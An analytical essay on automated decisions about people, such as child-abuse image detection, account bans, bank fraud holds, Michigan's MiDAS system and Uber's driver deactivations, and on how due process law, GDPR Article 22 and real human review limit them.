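Companies find child abuse images in two ways. The first, matching, justifies automated action much better than the second, because a person has already made the difficult judgement and the software only has to recognise the image. Specialists confirm that an image shows abuse and add its hash, a short digital fingerprint, to a shared list. Software then computes the hash of each upload and compares it with the list. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others still match after someone has resized or slightly edited the picture.

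The second way is to use a classifier on pictures that no specialist has seen. The classifier must estimate whether the person is a child and whether the picture is sexual, and it may have no information about why someone took it. A family's bath photo, a medical photo and an abuse image can share many features.

When a service checks a billion images, a small difference in error rates can greatly change what share of its flags are correct. If 10,000 of the images are copies of known abuse images, a matching tool that finds them all and wrongly matches one harmless image in 100 million makes about ten mistakes, so 99.9% of its matches are correct. If another 1,000 are new abuse images, a classifier that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one harmless image in 100,000 makes about 10,000 mistakes, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

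If someone adds a harmless picture to the matching list, every company that uses the list will repeat the mistake. A match also doesn't identify who uploaded the file. But a company can correct a bad entry once and find everyone it affected, which is much harder with a classifier's scattered errors.

In the first half of 2026, matching led to 12,614 reports at Anthropic, and the classifier for new material led to 2,018. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) doesn't show how many of these reports were correct.

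Those 2,018 may nevertheless include the most urgent cases. A known image can be many years old, while a new one may mean that someone is abusing a child now. The harm from waiting, H, can be greatest where the software is least reliable. The company can immediately block the image from spreading and put the case at the front of a review queue staffed day and night. Closing the account before a person reviews the case would do little more to protect the child.

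### A father's photographs for the doctor

Human review doesn't always correct a classifier. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported in August 2022 on a San Francisco father, whom she called Mark. In February 2021 his toddler had a swollen penis, and a nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the infection. But Mark's phone had copied the photographs to his Google account, and Google's software flagged them.

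Two days after he took them, Google disabled the account. He lost his email, contacts and family photographs. Because Google was also his mobile provider, he lost his phone number too, which made it harder to get into his other accounts.

Hill writes that a human moderator would have checked the flagged photographs before Google reported Mark. Google later told her that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness. It also said that a further search of his account had turned up an older video they considered problematic, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like a private family moment. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account.

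The San Francisco police got a warrant for everything in Mark's account, reviewed the contents, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account.

So the decisive failure came after the classifier's mistake. The moderators seem to have judged whether the picture looked like abuse, which the software had already done. The police investigator couldn't reach Mark, but could examine everything in his account, including his messages and internet searches. A reviewer can correct a classifier's mistake much more easily with evidence that the classifier didn't have.

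US law required Google to report what its staff believed was abuse, but Google could have reopened the account after the police cleared its owner. The police's conclusion was better evidence than Google's software or moderators could provide, but the company apparently had no procedure for using it.

### When software handles the appeal

Constantin reports that in March 2026 Meta said it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of employees, including people who did that work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

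In March, Meta told Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online to nearly a million followers, that it would delete their accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), citing CBC News, reports that she learned within minutes of appealing that her case was closed. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she expected to include human support, but a chatbot closed her ticket. A person could have refused her appeal that quickly, but only without reviewing much of the account. Nobody outside Meta knows why it banned her, so the ban may have been correct.

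Meta responds that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. A spokesman added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts that The New York Times asked about. The claim about accuracy is plausible, since human moderators work fast and get tired. It is a good argument for letting AI make more of the first decisions, but a much weaker one for letting AI decide appeals.

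Suppose software wrongly bans 1,000 people and they all appeal. If human reviewers get 20% of these cases wrong, 200 people stay banned. Software that makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on ordinary cases could still do worse on these appeals, because similar software has already misjudged every one of them. If it repeats the mistake 60% of the time, 600 people stay banned. The best reviewer for an appeal is one who makes different mistakes from the first judge, even if that reviewer is less accurate on average.

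AI could still collect the evidence, ask the user for an explanation and immediately restore accounts in obvious cases, while leaving every refusal to a person. Software that can restore accounts needs protection from hackers, who used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May.

### The Oversight Board's first account ban

Meta funds an independent body, the Oversight Board, to review some of its decisions. On 4 June 2026 the board published its first ruling on a permanent ban. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The board agreed with Meta's decision to ban him.

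People at Meta acted too late in this case. They found the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. An automated block on the two posts would have protected her much sooner, and a person could then have decided what to do about the account.

Meta had already restricted the account ten times in a year, seven times for 30 days each, but these restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live. On Instagram, Meta had no penalty between that restriction and a permanent ban. The board suggests a read-only period, in which a user keeps the account but can't post. This would harm a wrongly accused user far less than a ban, since they would keep their photographs, contacts and messages.

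The board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, many from people who said Meta had banned them without a reason or a working appeal. It responded with principles for the whole industry. The board said companies should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, and keep the reasons and the appeal form available after the ban. It also said users should be able to explain themselves in writing, and human reviewers should take borderline cases first. With the detailed reasons the board asks for, the woman in Texas could have known which post to explain.

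In 2018, civil society groups and academics published similar standards, the Santa Clara Principles. Under these, companies should publish their moderation numbers, notify affected users and offer an appeal to a person who didn't make the first decision. EFF, a digital rights group, cited the principles in 2020 when platforms turned to automation. YouTube says a senior reviewer who didn't order the removal hears each appeal, which meets the standard for appeals.

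These standards are voluntary, although the EU's Digital Services Act makes some similar duties binding. The board made no formal recommendations to Meta in this case, which it treated as a pilot. Its charter doesn't let it hear appeals from banned users, so it could review this ban only because Meta had referred it.

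## Fraud detection: card holds, frozen bank accounts and Michigan's false accusations

When a bank's software blocks a card payment by mistake, the customer can often fix the problem before leaving the shop, while people whom Meta bans by mistake can wait weeks for an answer. In both cases software acts before an employee reviews the case, but the bank can ask the customer, who knows whether the payment is genuine.

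The software scores each payment for how likely it is to be fraud. It compares the amount, place, shop and device with the customer's past payments and with known frauds. The bank approves payments with low scores and refuses those with very high ones. For scores in between, it messages the customer to ask whether they made the payment. If the customer says yes, the payment can go through within a minute or so, and if not, the bank cancels the card.

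Asking customers to confirm flagged payments lets the bank check far more of them. Suppose the bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and worth $200 each. At a strict threshold, the software flags 700 of the fraudulent payments and 5,000 genuine ones. At a looser threshold, it flags 850 fraudulent payments and 20,000 genuine ones. If the bank refuses every flagged payment and each wrong refusal costs the customer $20, the looser threshold costs customers another $300,000 to stop another $30,000 of fraud. If the bank asks for confirmation instead, which takes 50 cents' worth of a genuine customer's time, the extra cost is $7,500. The looser threshold is then worthwhile, provided the thief can't answer the message.

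Confirmation fails if the thief also has the customer's phone, or if the customer is abroad without a signal. It also fails when a fraudster has talked the customer into sending the money, for example by pretending to be from the bank and persuading them to move their savings to a "safe" account. If the bank then asks whether they made the payment, the customer will truthfully say yes.

### A British hold with a deadline

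Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay such payments. According to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, the bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer is acting dishonestly. It may then hold the payment for up to four business days, but no longer than it needs to contact the customer or someone else who can help, such as the police. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) adds that the bank must establish its grounds by the end of the next business day.

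The bank has to tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what information would help. It also has to pay any interest and charges the delay directly causes, such as a late fee on a credit card bill. It doesn't have to pay for wider losses, such as a missed investment.

This gives banks a reason to delay too many payments. Suppose a £5,000 payment looks suspicious. If it is fraud, the bank may have to reimburse the customer under a separate rule that took effect the same month. If it is genuine, the delay costs the customer £20 in late fees and a £200 discount, and the bank must repay only the late fees. If the bank counted only its own costs, it would delay the payment once the probability of fraud passed 0.4%. If it counted all of the customer's losses, the threshold would be 4.2%.

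A bank needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it can delay a payment. The FCA says that the suspicion must have an objective factual basis, and that an unusual payment is a reason to make inquiries but isn't necessarily suspicious. A bank therefore can't delay a payment just because its own calculations favour a delay. A minimum standard of evidence is useful whenever the organisation estimating the harms doesn't bear all of them, and AI companies are also in that position.

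Some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious after four days but had learned nothing new. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change the rules on when a bank may refuse a payment, so the bank must decide whether to make the payment and can't extend the hold. During the hold, the bank may also try to talk the customer out of paying. Firms had pointed out that a victim who still trusts the fraudster could send the money through another bank.

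### Bank of America stops investigating

The hold on a British payment gives the bank time to investigate. In 2020, Bank of America used software to avoid investigating at all.

Twelve US states paid unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards run by the bank. When cardholders reported money stolen from their accounts, the bank had to investigate. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, staff could compare the location of a withdrawal with the cardholder's home, check cash machine camera footage or contact the cardholder. But millions of people lost their jobs during the pandemic, and reports of theft surged over the summer.

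On 28 September 2020, the bank replaced these checks with an automated filter that looked for three indicators. If a report met any one of them, the software decided that no theft had taken place. The bank also froze the account and refused new benefit payments into it, so people who reported a theft could lose the rest of their benefits as well as the stolen money.

The CFPB found that the bank had wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports this way. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFPB doesn't say how many reports the filter rightly rejected, so the filter's precision is unknown. Some of the people reporting thefts were surely lying. But the bank treated suspicion as proof, even though it acknowledged in an internal presentation that September that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

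US law already gave banks a better way to handle the backlog. A bank normally has ten business days to investigate a reported theft. It can take 45 days, and in some cases 90, if it provisionally returns the disputed money to the customer's account within those ten days. The customer can then pay the rent while the bank investigates, and the bank bears more of the cost of its own delay. By rejecting reports automatically, Bank of America could close cases without investigating them or advancing the money.

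The bank didn't always act quickly, either. From 4 October to 2 December, the filter kept flagging accounts, but the bank accidentally failed to freeze them. After discovering the problem, it froze them around 17 December, except where it had reversed its decision or the cardholder had asked it to reconsider. By then, some of the flags were ten weeks old. A freeze could still keep future benefits from a fraudster, but the bank could no longer argue that it hadn't had time to check.

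### Getting a card unfrozen

Californians had particular trouble. The bank's rejection letters didn't mention the freeze. From December the bank sent a separate letter several days after freezing an account, but some people never got one. Cardholders spent hours a day on the phone, and some phone agents wrongly told them that the state had frozen their accounts.

To regain access, they generally had to prove their identity to California's unemployment agency instead of to the bank. In July 2020, the agency had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week. In August, it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The bank was in contact with the agency at least weekly that summer but didn't warn it about the freezes.

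Until March 2021, the bank made an exception only for people in particular hardship whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. Other people went weeks or months without their benefits, and some lost their homes or cars. Many AI users suspect that public complaints get accounts back faster, as they did at this bank.

On 18 March 2021, the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, which it could have done from the start. A block also stopped all spending, but the cardholder could lift it by proving their identity to the bank. Suppose a wrongful freeze costs a jobless person $1,500 and a correct one keeps $3,000 from a fraudster. A wrongful block costs $20, and a correct one saves $2,700 because a few fraudsters pass the identity check. With these figures, a block is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 0.7%,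 and a freeze is better than a block only when it is above 83%.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the banking regulator, the OCC (2022), fined it another $125 million. Together the fines come to about $1,200 for each wrongly rejected report, and the bank also had to compensate the people it harmed. The CFPB barred the bank from rejecting a theft report on these cards, or freezing an account, solely because of an automated filter. This rules out even a one-hour freeze while an employee reviews the case. The British approach of a short hold with a deadline would stop more thieves, though the CFPB's caution is understandable after what the bank did.

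### How Michigan's software found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called MiDAS accuse people of fraud, fine them and collect the money. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules called logic trees.

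MiDAS first looked for mismatches between the wages employers had reported and what people had told the agency. When it found one, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. Failing to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, led to a finding of fraud. So did certain answers, even if the person had said that any mistake was unintentional. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, the software issued a demand for payment, and if they didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

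Some of the mismatches came from averaging wages over a quarter. Employers reported wages quarterly, but benefits depended on weekly earnings. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first eight weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other five. Averaged over all thirteen weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she seems to have been working while she claimed.

The questionnaire gave people little chance to explain. It left out the facts behind the accusation and any warning that not answering would count as fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a Sixth Circuit federal appeals case about MiDAS.

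Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in that case, stopped claiming benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and, because she didn't reply, found a year later that she had committed fraud. It billed her $34,475, of which $7,095 was for benefits and the rest was a penalty of four times that amount. She thought she had finished with the agency, and admitted deleting some of its emails. Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency's letters to her kept coming back undelivered while it took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages.

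A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommended decisions. The agency automated the decisions instead. Employees handled some cases, but they used the same logic trees, so they also had to treat silence as fraud and would make the same mistake as the software.

### What the 93% figure means

Reports about MiDAS often say it was wrong 93% of the time. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives this figure for a state review of some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The figure comes from 22,427 reviewed cases, and the state found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency finished a larger review the following summer, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review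 of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial review, late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer-only findings that nobody had appealed, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings with an investigator involved that nobody had appealed, 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% is the better figure for the software alone, because it covers all the computer-only findings that people hadn't appealed, while the earlier review covered only some of the cases. The 44% shows that involving an investigator didn't guarantee a sound decision, but it doesn't show how many mistakes investigators prevented, because the cases that reached them may already have been different.

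The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had still received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. MiDAS may have been fairly good at finding overpayments, but the penalty was for fraud, which depends on intent, and the software couldn't judge intent. AI companies can make a similar mistake if they ban a user for being a hacker because a classifier detected a conversation about hacking.

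The review also shows that the absence of an appeal is weak evidence that a finding was correct. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The agency reversed about 70% of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Most of Anthropic's bans also go unappealed. Its error rate is probably much lower than Michigan's, since many of the accounts it bans must belong to spammers, but the Michigan agency also thought its system worked before it reviewed the cases.

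### Little reason to hurry

The agency had often paid the benefits months or years earlier, so waiting a few more weeks for a person to review these cases before acting would rarely have cost it anything. For those payments, H, the harm that acting before review prevents, was close to zero. H was higher for people still receiving benefits, because the agency might have kept paying someone who wasn't entitled to the money.

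The state also made money from the penalties. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. This doesn't prove that anyone wanted false accusations, but the agency's finances would have looked healthy while the system was failing.

In September 2015, a US Labor Department official told the Michigan agency's director that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. She had switched off the automatic findings in August, after employees warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Michigan later passed a law against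 fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910. He appealed on time, but the state's hearing office sent his appeal back to the agency, which took his tax refund while the case was unresolved. In September 2015, the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned his money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people in his position could also sue the state for damages.

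The state settled that case for $20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) reports that more than 3,000 people would share it, so the average payment would be at most about $6,700. The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Separately, the agency had agreed in 2017 to refund more than $20.8 million.

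The federal case went less well for the people MiDAS had accused. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit allowed it to proceed because, if the allegations were true, the agency had taken people's benefits and tax refunds without a proper hearing. But in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the same court ruled that two supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs, who had received notices and had 30 days to object before the agency took anything. The court found that no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate, but it didn't decide whether they were.

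### The test from Mathews v. Eldridge

The US Constitution forbids governments from taking someone's property without "due process of law". Courts often decide how much process a person is due by using a test from Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 Supreme Court case. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. He argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped.

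Under the test, a court considers what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help. It weighs these against the public interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Eldridge lost because the Supreme Court thought that medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, that disability benefits didn't depend on being poor, and that a full hearing with back pay was available later. Six years earlier, in Goldberg v. Kelly, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on.

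The test can be written as a rough formula. If an extra safeguard lowers the chance of a mistake from e₀ to e₁, a mistake costs the person L, and the safeguard costs the public B, then the safeguard is worth having when

(e₀ − e₁)L > B.

Judges don't calculate this, and they give some interests more weight than their dollar value. The formula concerns how much checking should come before the action, whereas the decision rule compares acting now with waiting.

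A person should clearly have examined each of MiDAS's fraud findings before the agency acted on it. If a proper examination takes an hour and costs $40, and a false finding of fraud costs the accused person $5,000, the examination pays for itself if it prevents one mistake in 125 cases. The agency later reversed 85% of its computer-only findings. Examining all 40,195 would have cost about $1.6 million and occupied eleven or twelve people for the 22 months that the system ran. The money would have been well spent only if the examiners were free to disagree with the system's logic trees.

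### Acting first and holding the hearing afterwards

Courts let officials act before a hearing when waiting is dangerous. In North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy poultry that inspectors thought was rotten, because people might otherwise have eaten it. The owner could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong.

The evidence for a suspension matters too. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), a regulator had suspended a bank president after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found good reason to suspect him. The law also entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one, and to a decision within 60 days after the hearing.

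A hearing may be worthless if it comes after the penalty has been served. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York racing officials suspended a trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but ruled that the lack of a guaranteed prompt decision was unconstitutional, because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

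OpenAI's seven-day cybersecurity suspensions could have the same flaw if appeals are slow. A classifier's flag is weaker evidence than a grand jury's charge. If only 8% of flags are correct, as in the first worked example, the review should come within hours. Stopping an agent that seems to be copying a stolen database is more like seizing the poultry, because the harm could be complete before anyone can hold a hearing.

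### Should AI companies follow the same test?

The constitutional right to due process binds governments, so a user whom Anthropic or OpenAI bans can't demand a hearing under Mathews v. Eldridge. An exception applies when a company does the government's work. Two private contractors that had helped Michigan build MiDAS argued that the Constitution didn't apply to them, and the district court rejected the argument. In the Bank of America case, the regulators relied on consumer protection and banking laws rather than the Constitution. Some European rules on automated decisions also bind private companies, and drivers whom Uber accused of fraud have used them.

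An AI company could still adopt the test voluntarily. One reason to do so is that a mistaken suspension can cost a business as much as losing a licence would, and the business has no more say in the company's rules than Cahoo had in the logic trees. The test would also require almost nothing before a company blocks one reply, but a good deal before it closes the accounts of a 60-person firm. To apply it, the company would have to judge whether a particular safeguard would prevent enough mistakes to be worth its cost, which is more useful than a general promise of human oversight.

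The case against requiring AI companies to give notice and a hearing before suspending an account is that they aren't governments. Most banned users can open an account with a competitor, whereas a jobless person in Michigan couldn't claim benefits from another state's agency. Governments usually know whom they are accusing, but a spammer can create a thousand accounts and demand a hearing for each, and honest customers would end up paying for those hearings. Advance notice would also let attackers copy what they wanted before the hearing.

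Due process didn't protect people very well in Michigan either. They could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and finally the courts. Hardly anyone did, and compensation took more than eight years. Gilman argues in a law journal article on automated fraud detection in welfare that due process and other existing legal protections are inadequate. A company that copied Michigan's formal procedure could offer just as many appeals and still end up with the same wrong decisions.

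The objections are strongest against hearings before a suspension and against giving every free account the same rights. They are much weaker against a prompt review afterwards for customers who pay or whose work depends on the account. Such a review doesn't warn an attacker, and a spammer with a thousand free accounts wouldn't qualify. An AI company could promise these customers a decision within one working day by a person with the authority to overrule the monitor. If it missed the deadline, it could let the customer use a weaker model until someone had reviewed the case, so that its backlog wouldn't keep an innocent customer locked out.

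## Uber's deactivated drivers and European law on automated decisions

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits when organizations, including private companies, can let software alone make important decisions about people. Four Uber drivers relied on it in court after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed each case, so the judges had to decide how much a reviewer must do for a decision not to count as made by software alone.

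### What Uber's reviewers did

Uber told all four drivers that the closure was final, but told only one what the accusation was. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, Uber described a two-stage process in which software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to look for possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then decided. Internal protocols, it said, required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków and, by Uber's account, investigated every case by hand.

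De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. This was enough at first, because the district court accepted, based on Uber's explanation, that it was "meaningful human intervention".

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done in these cases, but Uber couldn't explain how they had influenced the decisions. Nothing showed that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision. On 4 April 2023, it ruled that Uber hadn't shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court Chambers. The decisions about those three drivers were therefore solely automated and broke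 the law.

The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really decided.

Uber had to show that the review was real, and a description of the procedure didn't show that. The ruling doesn't establish that the three drivers were innocent or that the reviewers did nothing. The reviewers may have read every file closely without recording it. An AI company in the same position would need notes of what each reviewer checked and figures on how often reviewers rejected the monitor's flags.

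### What the court ordered

The drivers also wanted to know how the software had assessed them. Uber replied that explaining this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court held that refusing to disclose anything was disproportionate. It ordered Uber to disclose which factors had counted and roughly how much weight each had, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Uber could perhaps have told a driver that long routes counted for more than cancelled trips, without saying how many extra kilometres triggered a flag.

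Six months later, the district court found that Uber still hadn't complied in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by the drivers' union ADCU, says that Uber had supplied only more information about the human review. By then Uber owed €4,000 a day for 146 days, and the total was still growing.

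The driver whom Uber had interviewed got no explanation of the software, because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A company that adds a real reviewer can therefore avoid both the duty to explain its algorithm and the restriction on using it. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Metikoš notes that Austria's data protection authority granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision wasn't fully automated.

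The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened the right where it applies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the software had used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

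### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this restriction as a prohibition, so a company has to comply even if nobody objects.

A decision isn't solely automated if a person plays a meaningful part in it. European regulators say in their guidance that this person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2025 draft, the Dutch regulator added that reviewers must actually overrule the software when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

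The Amsterdam court found that losing an Uber account had both kinds of effect. It ended the driver's contract, which is a legal effect, and stopped the driver from earning money through the app. Blocking one chatbot reply would almost never have either effect, but banning a user might, depending on what they used the account for.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

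- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person. The regulators' guidance reads "necessary" strictly, so a company can't rely on this if a less intrusive method would work. The guidance accepts that a very large number of cases can make routine human review impractical.
- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. The GDPR's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. A company's own terms of service aren't a law.
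- **Consent:** the person explicitly agrees. Clicking to accept standard terms is unlikely to be enough.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the affected person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This can happen afterwards, so software may act first as long as a real review is available. Outside these exceptions, a human must take part before the decision takes effect.

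Article 22 has no general exception for emergencies. American courts let officials act before a hearing when waiting is dangerous, but a European company's decision has to fall under one of the article's three exceptions even then. The company could argue, for example, that it can't run a secure service for its customers without immediately stopping a thief who is copying their data. A large H is enough to justify acting on weak suspicion under the decision rule, but under Article 22 it matters only if it helps to show that the automated decision was necessary.

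### When a score is already the decision

Companies often separate the software that scores a person from the employee who acts on the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice limited how far this separation protects them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. It gave a bank a poor score for one applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

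The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant could have nobody to turn to, because the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had not refused the application.

Lawyers can read this ruling narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, it covers only scores that one company passes to another, so it would apply to a firm that sells fraud scores to AI companies but not to a monitor that an AI company runs itself. On the broad reading, any score that nearly always settles the outcome counts as the decision, even if an employee of the same company signs off on it. The court's words about relying strongly on a score support the broad reading, but its reasoning fits the narrow one better, since a user whom OpenAI bans based on its own score knows which company to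 ask about it.

### Do reviewers correct the software?

Both rulings assume that a real reviewer would catch mistakes that the software makes. Research on this is mixed.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. This result is more worrying for account review than Anthropic's test of people approving an agent's commands in the middle of another job, because the radiologists were trained specialists looking at the evidence themselves.

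Employees at a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania did much better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a fault made the software show the wrong risk scores for some calls. The staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the software. They had heard the caller and could look up records, so they had ways to notice that a score made no sense.

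Reviewers' working conditions also seem to matter. Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. He warns that a reviewer's presence can make faulty software look acceptable, and wants agencies to show that the oversight works before they rely on it.

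A low rate of corrections doesn't by itself prove that the review is symbolic, because the software may be right. Suppose reviewers confirm 98 of every 100 holds. If the monitor's precision is 98%, they may be doing an excellent job. If its precision is 8%, as in the first worked example, at least 90 of the 98 confirmed holds are wrong. A company therefore needs an independent estimate of precision to interpret its confirmation rate. It could also add accounts known to be innocent to the queue and count how many of those holds the reviewers confirm.

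### The fine for temporary suspensions

The appeal court's ruling concerned permanent closures. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, and temporary suspensions were a large part of that case. The complaint came from 171 French drivers, but the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud. This included taking detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, explains that even the temporary suspensions counted as automated decisions with a significant effect, because no person took part and the drivers couldn't earn money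 through Uber. The Dutch regulator also found that the software had suspended drivers for low customer ratings, in some cases permanently, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority hasn't published a total. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, while the legal maximum is 4%. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has yet issued a final ruling.

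The decision rule does little to justify suspending drivers for suspected detours before a review. Suppose a suspended driver loses €120 a day and a dishonest one overcharges passengers by €60 a day. The break-even probability is then 120/180, or 67%, however long the review takes. Uber could also refund passengers after checking the route, which would bring H close to zero. Suspending first would be much easier to justify if the software suspected that someone was driving on another person's account, because passengers would be riding with a driver Uber had never vetted.

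### Changes to the law in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. It would also settle part of the argument over contracts by stating that a company may leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it.

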